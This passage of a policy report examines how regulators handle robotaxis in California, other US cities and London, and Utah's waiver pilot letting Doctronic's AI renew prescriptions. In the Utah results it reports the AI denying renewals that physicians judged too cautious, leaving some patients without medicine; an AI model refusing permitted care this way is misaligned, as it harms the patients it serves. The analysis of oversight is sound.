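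Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licenses, the California DMV announced on February 17 in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the accusations. It also sued to overturn the ruling, which it says unfairly portrays the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

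The prospect of a month without sales in California was evidently enough to make Tesla change a product name it had defended through a full hearing. But the change came more than four and a half years after the first advertisements, and buyers saw the misleading names for much of that time. The case also changed only the software's name. A more accurate name may make drivers a little less likely to trust the system too much, but the system drives as it did before.

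### California's enforcement steps since 2026

The DMV's April 2026 rules give it several steps it can take before suspending a permit. The process can start when a police officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law. Officers write traffic tickets to drivers, so since July 1 they have been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The notice must identify the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the car's license plate (*Vehicle Code section 38752*, Public.Law).

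The company has 72 hours to report the notice to the DMV. Phil Ting, the legislator behind the 2024 law that created the notices, told Land Line, a trucking magazine, that with enough data the department could track safety better and adjust permits when necessary. A notice therefore mainly gives the DMV information, and its value depends on how often officers happen to be watching. It's unclear how many notices police have issued since July, if any.

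The DMV can follow up with a Preliminary Information Notice, which obliges the company to answer questions. According to Covington, the questions can cover subjects including traffic violations, operation outside the permit and risky vehicle behavior. This is the power that would have mattered most in October 2023, when the DMV depended on what Cruise chose to show it.

If the answers are worrying, the department can limit the number of cars or restrict where, how fast, or in what weather they drive. The last steps are suspension and revocation, for which the grounds include an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death and an "imminent hazard." Covington observes that the DMV has discretion in applying these grounds. The department appears free to skip the milder steps when a case is serious enough.

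During emergencies, companies must also answer calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds. When a local emergency official closes an area electronically (emergency geofencing), companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or stay out. The California DMV says it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate a closure, depending on the circumstances.

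The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, also bars the DMV from renewing or reinstating a permit, or approving a larger operating area, unless the manufacturer certifies that it fully complies with a set of duties to first responders. These duties include training responders to use the vehicle's override system. A company that wants to expand therefore has a strong reason to meet them, and the DMV doesn't have to interrupt existing service to enforce them.

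### The December 2025 power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections, some of them blocking traffic, and the company paused its service until the next day. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

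No single car had done anything very dangerous. It is cautious for one car to wait for help at a broken traffic light, but hundreds of cars waiting for the same small group of people can block streets that fire engines need. Testing cars one at a time would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because it depends on how many cars need help at once.

The DMV and the utilities commission both said they were looking into the outage, and neither suspended Waymo's permits. In May 2026, before approving Waymo's expansion, the commission's staff asked the company how it protected riders during disruptions. The DMV's new rules require companies to report vehicles that get stuck. They also include the geofencing power, though the legislature had created it in 2024, well before the outage.

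Geofencing probably wouldn't have solved the problem. The two-minute deadline applies to the company's instruction, and a car that won't cross a dark intersection can't leave the area even when told to. Closing the area early would have helped somewhat by keeping more cars from driving in. A rule aimed at the cause would set a minimum number of remote workers per hundred cars, or require the company to show that its cars can get out of the way without help.

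### The freeway restriction on Waymo

The DMV's freeway restriction of November 11, 2026, covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on other streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel.

Waymo's cars had been driving into closed construction zones since at least the spring. The company recalled its software in June after 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and kept the cars off freeways until it had an update (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that "prior restrictions and corrective actions" had followed incidents on May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars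 entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions near Burlingame and that the episodes were largely isolated. It also says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Potter notes. That figure could be right and still not address the DMV's concern, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous to people repairing a freeway at night, who make up a tiny share of the people it passes. The DMV acted before a worker was hit, which a court awarding damages could not have done.

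The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timeline. It also did not tell the public promptly. The news came out on November 17, six days after the order took effect.

### Getting a permit back

A robotaxi company that loses its DMV permit also loses its permission to carry passengers, and the rules for getting that permission back are unclear. The utilities commission's 2018 decision on pilot programs requires the commission to decide whether the company can safely resume. Under its 2020 decision on deployment, the passenger permit stays suspended until the DMV restores its own permit, but the decision doesn't specify whether the commission must also review the case.

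The draft that Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed in September 2026 would settle how a suspended passenger permit is restored. After the DMV restores its own permit, the company would send commission staff proof of that and evidence that it had fixed the problem behind the suspension. Staff could then restore the passenger permit themselves. If the fix materially changed the approaches in a driverless deployment company's passenger safety plan, the company would have to file a new plan for staff approval and public comment. Staff could refer a case to the commissioners if it raised a new question of law or policy, a serious factual dispute, or another matter that called for the commission's discretion.

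Companies and local governments disagreed mostly about who should decide:

- Waymo wanted staff to handle reinstatement in every program, with the commissioners available for unusual cases.
- Zoox wanted pilot permits restored automatically when the suspension had nothing to do with passenger safety. It accepted that the commissioners should decide on deployment permits after systemic failures.
- San Francisco's transportation agency and airport would have let staff restore only pilots with a safety driver, and only when the suspension didn't involve safety or misleading customers or the commission.
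- Local branches of the Service Employees International Union wanted approval from state and local agencies, and public input.
- The California Airports Council opposed restoring a pilot permit at all after a suspension for alleged deception.

Baker's draft, which is closest to Waymo's position, has no special rule for companies that mislead regulators. This is odd, given that the commission's best-known case was about a company doing that. If Cruise had won back its DMV permit, the draft would have allowed staff to treat the deception as a matter for the commissioners, but wouldn't have required it. There is a decent argument for flexibility, since an employee's mistake on a phone call is different from a plan to hide evidence. But when staff rely on a company's written assurance that a problem is fixed, they need to be able to trust the company.

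The draft also covers only suspended permits. Waymo's permit remains in force with a new limit, so the commission's proposed process would apparently not apply when the DMV lets the company's cars back on the freeway.

### Is suspension a stronger threat than a fine?

The California cases give some evidence, though there are only a few of them and they differ in many ways.

| Case | Sanction | Time from the event | What followed |
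|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise (DMV) | Suspension of both driverless permits, no end date | 22 days | Driverless service in California ended for good |
| Cruise (utilities commission) | $112,500 penalty | About 8 months | Cruise paid; passenger permit stayed suspended |
| Tesla (DMV) | Threat of a 30-day suspension of its dealer license | Over 4½ years | Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing |
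| Waymo (DMV) | Ban from freeways, no end date | 6 days | Waymo paused freeway rides in every market |

A suspension can cost a company far more than a fine. Waymo says it provides more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, CBS News reported. If we assume an average fare of $20, a one-month suspension would cost the company about $20 million in revenue. A month of fines at the rate Cruise paid would cost $225,000, or about a ninetieth as much. So even if regulators were 50 times less likely to suspend Waymo than to fine it, the expected loss from a suspension would still be larger. This comparison is rough, because a company that isn't running its cars saves on electricity, cleaning and repairs, and because a legislature could raise the maximum fine. Unlike a fine of any size, a suspension also removes the hazard while the company works on it.

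The objection is that regulators won't suspend a permit once enough people depend on the service. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* says the DMV rarely takes drastic action against manufacturers and cites Cruise as the main precedent. Cruise was also fairly easy to suspend, because San Franciscans who wanted a driverless taxi could still call a Waymo. If the DMV suspended Waymo, which the California Assembly Transportation Committee has described as "the only AV company with a deployment permit," most of those riders would have no driverless alternative. With Tesla, the department rejected even the month-long manufacturing halt proposed by the administrative law judge. *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* (Mui and Nieves, 2025) reported that the department held off in the hope that Tesla would fix its claims.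 Outside transport, Utah refused to suspend an AI prescribing pilot.

It's hard to tell whether regulators in these cases were hesitant or used good judgment. Tesla did correct its claims, so a sales halt would have punished dealers and buyers for little gain. Banning Waymo from freeways kept its cars off the roads where they were failing and let the rest of the service continue. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after the May incidents, and Waymo's cars still drove into another construction zone, which could suggest that regulators were too timid. But that failure may have had more to do with Waymo's software than with how severe a penalty it faced. Waymo had strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, and thought it had done so when it returned to the freeways. No penalty can make a company fix something it doesn't yet know how to fix, so in that situation the regulator has to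 keep the cars away from the hazard.

The threat of a severe penalty can also backfire. If a company expects to lose its permit whenever it reports a bad crash, it has more reason to leave things out of the report. The DMV's order against Cruise gives companies a reason to report fully, because it treated the misleading account as a separate ground for suspension. But companies must expect to be caught for this to deter them, and the DMV caught Cruise only because another agency had seen the rest of the video. Regular data and the power to demand answers probably matter as much as the size of the penalty.

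Refusing an expansion may be the most usable threat against a popular service, since nobody loses a ride they already have. But California weakens this threat by splitting oversight between two agencies. Commission staff let Waymo begin paid service in its new areas in August 2026, three months after the May incidents and three months before the freeway ban. Judging the quality of the driving was outside the staff's remit.

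## How much say do cities and airports have?

Robotaxis drive on city streets, and when one stops in front of a fire engine, a city employee usually has to deal with it. Cities nonetheless have little control over the permits. An American city has only the powers its state gives it, and a state can displace local rules with its own law, which lawyers call preemption. (Federal law can displace state rules in the same way.)

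Texas goes furthest in limiting cities' authority. Since 2017, its law has barred them from imposing a franchise or other regulation on the operation of automated vehicles. California has no ban that broad, but it gives licensing power to two state agencies rather than to cities. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency runs the city's transit and manages its streets, but its *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023) states that cities "do not have permitting authority" over automated vehicles. Cities keep some general powers over their streets, such as closing an area in an emergency.

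Minnesota has no specific rules on driverless cars (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Its traffic laws are generally written for cars with a driver who can take responsibility. The lack of state rules leaves room for a city to set its own, but the city can't be sure a court would uphold them.

### San Francisco's challenge to Waymo's permit

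In January 2023, San Francisco protested Waymo's application to charge for driverless rides. The city was in the first part of California where the company sought to do so. In the protest, the city's transportation agency, SFMTA, praised Waymo for consulting the people who run the city's transportation network and hoped that automated driving would make streets safer. But it objected that the "nearly unrestrained scope of service" was too much for a first attempt at paid driverless rides. The city had already seen new problems with driverless cars in the months after the utilities commission approved a first, small commercial service.

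When the commission published a draft approval, the city complained that it contained no conditions. SFMTA wrote that new hazards had appeared since January and public complaints had risen significantly, but that the draft relied on a complete safety plan that seemed reasonable under a much earlier commission decision. The commissioners approved the permit that August. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) found that Waymo had met the requirements of the 2020 decision on deployment. On local control, the commission noted that cities could issue traffic tickets (Los Angeles Times, 2023), but this was a weak answer because a driverless car has no driver to ticket.

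The city and its county transportation authority asked a state appeals court to overturn the approval. At the November 2024 hearing, they argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). They lost the case, *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*, in January 2025.

The city had to overcome a very deferential standard of review. The California constitution creates the utilities commission, and courts strongly presume that its findings are correct. According to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment*, a summary of the case by the law firm Perkins Coie, the court would reverse only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions" the commission reached.

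The city mainly argued that the commission had considered the safety of passengers but ignored everyone else on the street. The court accepted the commission's reason, that the DMV is responsible for road safety and knows far more about it. The commission had chosen this approach in its 2020 decision, which nobody had challenged, so it didn't have to reconsider it for each applicant.

The city also argued that an advice letter was the wrong procedure for such a controversial permit. The court replied that the commission may set its own procedures and that the 2020 decision called for an advice letter.

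San Francisco offered a figure suggesting that self-driving cars crash more often than average human drivers. The court rejected it as an "extrapolated number," according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025), because it came from limited data and didn't account for differences such as whether the human drivers were in rural areas. The record contained few incidents with driverless Waymo cars, mostly minor, and the court considered this enough to support the commission's finding of a "good safety record." Isolated traffic violations didn't change the result, since the commission denies or revokes a passenger permit only for "repeated or egregious" ones.

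I think the court was right about the crash figure, but a city in San Francisco's position will always have trouble producing a better one, because the companies hold most of the data. Timing is the more important lesson for other cities. By Waymo's account, the commission considered local control in 2020 and declined to give cities a veto because that would have created a patchwork of local rules. The time to fight that decision was before any company could charge for driverless rides in California, when the state's cities had almost no experience to cite.

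Other local governments have since faced the same obstacle. TechSpot reported that in 2024, San Mateo County and Los Angeles tried to delay Waymo's expansion until cities had more authority, but the commissioners overruled them.

### The evidence from the 2025 power outage

The city gathered much better evidence after the court ruled. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark intersections. The commission later asked how this had affected emergency services, and the fullest answer is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

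The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. In seven of the incidents, cars blocked transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

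Waymo voluntarily disclosed that 829 of its cars had been operating in the outage area and that they had 1,593 stoppages longer than two minutes. It said the car drove on by itself after 96 percent of these stoppages. In the other 4 percent, or about 64 stoppages, someone may have had to come and move the car.

The city acknowledged that these numbers have limits. It keeps the records to run emergency services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Busy employees also left many incidents unrecorded. But the DMV and the commission wouldn't normally have a dispatcher's call log as evidence, and this one describes harm to people outside the car, which the commission had left to the DMV.

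The city couldn't see where each car had stopped or for how long, because Waymo had asked the commission to keep those details confidential. SFMTA wanted them made public. It also asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies on the drafts and test the plans in joint exercises, though none of these changes would give the city a veto.

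SFMTA also observed that companies cooperate best with local agencies "when a permitting decision is pending." This is an argument for giving cities a formal role when a company wants to expand, even if the state makes the decision.

California has since addressed part of the problem with a new rule that penalizes robotaxi companies if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The rule would cover a delay like the ambulance's, but not a car that holds up a fire engine for ten minutes, even though ten minutes can matter a great deal in a fire.

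### San Diego's protest

The same 2020 decision was also an obstacle for San Diego's transit agency when it protested Waymo's expansion in early 2026. The agency warned of blocked trolley tracks and asked for a local say. Its taxicab committee argued that taxis face local oversight that ride-hailing companies largely avoid, and that robotaxis would widen the gap.

Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that both protests were attempts to "relitigate" that decision, and that the question of local control belonged in the commission's open rulemaking. The commission had dismissed similar arguments when it approved Waymo's and Cruise's driverless services in August 2023.

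This was probably the correct reading of the rules, but it means a city can't use a permit application to dispute the policy behind the permit, however much has happened since the commission set that policy. At the commission, cities can dispute the policy only through the rulemaking, and Commissioner Matthew Baker's September draft gave them no new power over their streets. On October 29, drivers and local officials rallied outside the commission's meeting to demand more local control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

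In November, San Diego officials renewed their call for local control of driverless vehicles. They had two new reasons: the DMV's ban on Waymo's freeway driving and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

### Minneapolis tries to write its own rules

Minnesota's legislature considered bills on driverless cars in spring 2026 but passed none. Members of both parties agreed that the state needed rules, but they disagreed about safety and the effect on the local economy. Waymo was already testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel, so several city council members wrote an ordinance.

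The proposed rules would have required a robotaxi company to get a city license and keep a "human monitor" behind the wheel. The monitor would have needed a driver's license and would have earned at least the minimum wage. The rules would have taken effect in October 2027, which supporters said gave the city time to study the issue and make changes.

Supporters of the monitor cited safety and jobs. Council member Robin Wonsley called the ordinance "very basic protection" while the city worked on fuller rules, and critics of the industry pointed to incidents elsewhere, such as Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Uber and Lyft drivers feared losing their work, and council member Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their earnings in the city while Waymo's revenue would go to Silicon Valley. Waymo called the ordinance a "de facto ban" and cited benefits for people who can't drive. Supporters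 of the technology also expected it to reduce crashes and end discrimination by drivers against disabled riders.

The safety argument and the jobs argument lead to different rules. If the monitor is there for safety, the company should be able to remove that person once the software has been shown to be safe, as California's staged permits allow. A requirement meant to protect jobs becomes more important as the software improves, because the company could then do without a driver. The council combined the two arguments, which makes it hard to say what evidence would justify lifting the requirement.

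Minneapolis's robotaxi ordinance advanced from committee on a 7–4 vote with two members absent (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). The full council approved it on October 1, and the next day Mayor Jacob Frey explained on television why he was vetoing it (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). Frey wanted the state to take the lead, and his office had called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to override the city.

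On October 15, the council failed to override the veto, voting 7–5 in favor when it needed nine votes, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters promised to try again. That week, the council in neighboring St. Paul told its planning commission to study driverless cars and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protection, as MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported.

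The veto also left unsettled whether Minneapolis had the authority to pass the ordinance. Frey's worry about provoking the state seems reasonable to me. A state task force recommended in 2025 that Minnesota allow driverless cars under new regulations, so a legislature that followed its advice might well override a city that required a driver. A city that asked for data and emergency plans instead would give the state less reason to intervene.

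### New York's second permit

To test automated vehicles on New York City streets, a company needs both the state's permission and a separate permit from the city's Department of Transportation. The department announced its first permit in August 2025, allowing Waymo to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

The permit covered only testing, so Waymo could not carry paying passengers under it. It ran for about a month, and the city later extended it. It is unclear whether Waymo still has a valid permit. Because the permit covered few cars and a short term, the city could watch the company closely and reconsider at each renewal. San Francisco had asked for something similar in 2023, when it objected to the scale of Waymo's first paid service, but it had no permit of its own to withhold.

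### Airports as property operators

A robotaxi company needs an airport's consent to serve passengers on airport property, which gives airports a power that cities lack. The airport controls the terminal roads and curbs much as a landlord would, and can set terms for businesses that use them.

San Francisco's position is odd as a result. The city owns San Francisco International Airport, so the government that couldn't add a single condition to Waymo's permit for downtown streets could set terms at the terminals. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) notified the utilities commission that it could carry passengers there under a commercial ground transportation permit from the airport. The permit works in phases, starting with tests in which a driver is present and moving to driverless operation later. (The source for the phases, *SFCTA reports Waymo permit at SFO, Zoox testing in city* (2025),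 is a machine-written summary of a public meeting, so the details may be imprecise.)

Las Vegas has a similar arrangement. Tesla has the state's approval for 5,000 cars, but it still needs the county aviation department's consent to serve the airport.

California's rules for airports differ between the commission's programs. Baker's September draft, from the California Public Utilities Commission, would change them as follows:

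| Program | Existing rule | Baker's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or deployment with a safety driver | Airport must authorize service | Company files the airport's written permission and can start at once |
| Driverless pilot (no fares) | No airport service | Company files the airport's permission, its DMV-approved operating area and an updated safety plan, then waits for staff approval |
| Driverless deployment | Airport must consent, and the company attests to this before starting | Same documents and wait as for a driverless pilot; companies already serving airports get 30 days to update their plans |

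For each additional airport, a driverless-vehicle company could state that its existing safety plan already covers the risks. Staff would have to approve any complete submission, which would leave the real decision to the airport. The draft explicitly finds that airports keep the authority to decide whether a company may carry passengers on their property.

The parties disagreed mainly over information. San Francisco's airport and the California Airports Council wanted the commission to require written consent and post it online, while Tesla and Zoox opposed posting. The draft adopts the airports' position. It doesn't adopt requests from Los Angeles's transportation department, unions and taxi workers for airport-specific data, such as trip counts and effects on congestion. An airport could presumably ask for that data as a term of its own permit.

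The commissioners appear to have adopted new airport rules unanimously on December 3, but the evidence is weak because it comes from *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), an AI-generated travel guide on a Chinese finance site. According to the guide, Waymo's stop at San Francisco's airport is at the rental car center, a train ride from the terminals. If that's right, the location makes the service less convenient, and it is a good example of a condition that matters to a local operator but that a state agency would be unlikely to think of.

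### London's consent and the request for more

Britain licenses robotaxis nationally but gives local authorities a veto over some services, which California refused to do. Under the current pilot scheme, a company can apply for an Automated Passenger Service permit to run a commercial service without a safety driver. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency handles applications on behalf of the transport secretary. If the service resembles a taxi or a prebooked private-hire car, the local licensing authority must consent before the company gets its permit (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026). In London, that authority is Transport for London (TfL), which also runs the city's public transport.

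The need for its consent gives TfL strong influence before a service begins but less control afterward. In October 2026, the transport committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, asked the government to let TfL issue and withdraw the permits itself and limit fleet sizes under the full regulations planned for 2027. The committee considered the present scheme suitable only for small early trials, and its review had not shown that London should have robotaxis at all.

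Mayor Sadiq Khan is also lobbying for more power and has suggested a cap, citing congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and private-hire drivers. None of these concerns depends on how well the software drives. A perfectly safe fleet could still fill the streets with empty cars waiting for passengers, and a national vehicle safety agency has little reason to examine that. But a cap intended to reduce traffic could also protect existing drivers from competition, and it would be hard to tell which purpose it served from the size of the cap alone.

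For now, London has little driverless service to cap. Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began offering rides on September 3 with a trained driver, licensed by Transport for London (TfL), in each car. TfL has approved the modifications for trials of up to 15 cars, which keep their ordinary private-hire licenses. Lyft's Freenow and the Chinese company Baidu are testing in the borough of Brent with safety operators and expect to carry the public in 2027.

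The committee has some public support. In a YouGov survey it commissioned in June, 42 percent of 1,053 Londoners opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29 percent supported them. Most had presumably never ridden in one, so their views may change quickly once a service opens.

### Sidewalk robots

Cities have had more freedom with delivery robots, because they usually manage their own sidewalks. In December 2017, San Francisco's supervisors created a permit for testing them. It allowed three robots per company and nine citywide. The robots could travel no faster than 3 miles per hour, could operate only in certain industrial districts, and had to have a person within 30 feet.

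These conditions make sense for sidewalks because a slow robot on an uncrowded sidewalk is unlikely to hurt anyone, and an attendant can move it out of the way of a wheelchair. But a company that has to pay someone to walk beside each robot saves nothing on delivery, so the terms allowed research but not a viable business. The human monitor that Minneapolis wanted in robotaxis is a similar requirement with the same economic effect. San Francisco could require an attendant because no state agency had taken over the licensing of sidewalk robots. Several states have since passed laws authorizing these robots and limiting what their cities may require.

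### Local knowledge and the patchwork problem

The case for local control is strongest where the risk depends on the place. City staff know which streets the fire engines use, where the trolley crosses traffic and how many people leave a stadium at once. Mistakes also take up city dispatchers' time and delay buses, but have almost no effect on the state agency that issued the permit.

The case against local control is that cars constantly cross city boundaries. Los Angeles County alone contains 88 cities. If each could set its own fleet limit, reporting format and rules on human monitors, a passenger might have to change cars at a city boundary. A large company could afford the lawyers to manage 88 permits, but a new competitor might not, so local control could end up protecting Waymo. Most cities also couldn't judge the driving software. The appeals court thought the DMV's knowledge of automated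 driving "far eclipse[d]" even the utilities commission's, and a small city would have less than either.

Cities can also have conflicts of interest. San Diego's transit agency regulates taxis and also runs buses and trolleys that compete with robotaxis for passengers. Its warning about blocked tracks could still be right, but the conflict is a reason not to give the agency a veto that no one can review.

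Most of what San Francisco asked for after the outage would avoid the patchwork. The state could keep a single permit and attach terms for particular places, such as streets to avoid during a parade or a minimum number of staff to move stalled cars. Before approving an expansion, it could give the affected cities the stoppage data they need and a fixed period to propose such terms, then answer their proposals in writing. Cities would then be heard while the company was still seeking approval, and the deadline would keep them from blocking an expansion by drawing out the consultation.

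## How do medical licensing rules apply to AI that treats patients?

Only a person can hold a medical license, whereas California can give a company a permit for driverless cars. When a physician uses an AI system to read a scan or choose a drug, the state medical board regulates that decision much as it would any other. The board can investigate whether relying on the system met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful physician would have done for that patient. If relying on it fell short of that standard, the board can reprimand the physician or suspend their license.

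In a 2024 report on AI in clinical practice, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents state medical boards nationally, endorsed holding physicians who choose to use AI accountable for the care they give. There don't seem to be any published cases of a board disciplining a physician for relying on AI. This may be because physicians use it carefully, or because boards depend heavily on complaints and a patient who gets a poor recommendation may never learn that software wrote it.

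The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears medical devices, including some software, based on whether they are safe and effective for their stated use. States decide who may practice medicine. In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, pointed to state "scope of practice" laws, which define what each kind of professional may do.

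Medical licensing laws work reasonably well when a physician makes the treatment decisions, but they don't provide for software that makes them alone. Utah has been testing a way around this since late 2025.

### Utah's temporary waivers

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company that thinks a state rule blocks its AI product can ask the office for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which temporarily waives the rule. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Utah's medical board advises the division but can't stop it from signing.

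The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the program's main purpose as gathering evidence about whether a rule should change. An agreement must state the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, what the company will tell users and what it will report. The agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can grant two extensions of 12 months each.

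The program is open to any industry, but health care companies have used it most. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI have agreements to renew prescriptions. Nolla Health can treat acne, and Expect Fitness can assess patients and guide them through physical therapy exercises. The office has also approved a tool that helps dentists make diagnoses from X-rays.

State and federal law both technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive only its own law, so its pilots also depend on the FDA not intervening. The agency has signaled that it doesn't plan to, but a later administration could take a different view.

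### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic runs a chatbot that answers health questions and sells video visits with physicians. It signed its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025, and the renewal service opened to patients in January 2026. The signed contract is public under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

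The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice, as long as the company follows its terms. It also waives some telehealth rules, including the duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

A source told Drug Topics (2026) that each Doctronic prescription renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, even in the later phases, when the AI will decide independently. The division agrees not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

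This is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched." Physicians ordinarily have reason to be careful because they can lose their license over a bad decision. Once renewals go out without prior review, the named physician has largely lost that reason. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but they can sue only after an injury.

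#### Which drugs, and how a renewal works

The AI can renew only the roughly 190 drugs on an attached list, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't start a drug or change a dose, and the list excludes controlled substances. The listed drugs vary widely in risk, from vitamin D and allergy tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners such as apixaban. Renewing a blood thinner by mistake could contribute to a fatal bleed.

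A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, what else they take, and whether they have had side effects, allergies or changes in their health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. The patient pays $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

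The AI must refer a case to a physician when it finds conflicting information, a possible complication or anything too complex for its guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any prescription the AI renews back to a physician.

#### Three phases of review

Physician review shrinks as the pilot advances:

- In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
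- In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterward.
- In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step. Each group of medications now needs 250 renewals of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. Under the original terms, 250 renewals of allergy tablets could have ended prior review for blood thinners.

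The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required scores. It also doesn't require the review to restart when the company changes its software, so Doctronic could pass phase one with one version and run phase two with another. California's driverless permits apparently have the same gap.

#### Insurance, reports and termination

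Doctronic must cover the state's losses if the pilot leads to claims against the state, but the signed agreement has no insurance clause. The office's FAQ, however, lists malpractice insurance for AI, or self-insurance, as a requirement for everyone in the program. The requirement may come from a later amendment. Self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay claims, and the FAQ gives no minimum amount.

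Every month, Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI approved and denied, how often reviewing physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also provide a random sample of cases. Doctronic has to report medical harm only for outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware." A patient who ends up in the hospital has little reason to tell a website that renewed a prescription six weeks earlier, so a report that lists no injuries is weak evidence that none occurred.

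If Doctronic breaks the terms, the office can demand more data and a plan to fix the problem, and can cancel the agreement if the plan isn't good enough. Either side can also end the agreement at any time without giving a reason. Doctronic has no right to stay in the program, whereas a robotaxi company facing suspension in California can ask for a hearing. Utah can therefore act faster than most licensing bodies.

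### What the pilot has found so far

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a short status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic's analysis rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office didn't yet have good evidence of benefits.

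Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second physician. At least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate for 97 percent of the recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and physicians considered 31 percent of those decisions too cautious.

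For every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. The first physician accepted about 65 or 66 of these, and about two had neither physician's support. The AI also turned away about nine patients whom a physician would probably have approved. Those patients lost time, and some may have gone without their medicine.

The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The "at least one of two" measure is also generous, because the second physician looked only at cases in which the first had hesitated, so cases where the first agreed too readily went unchecked. The office has started an independent review, which could be much more informative if its reviewers don't see the AI's recommendation first.

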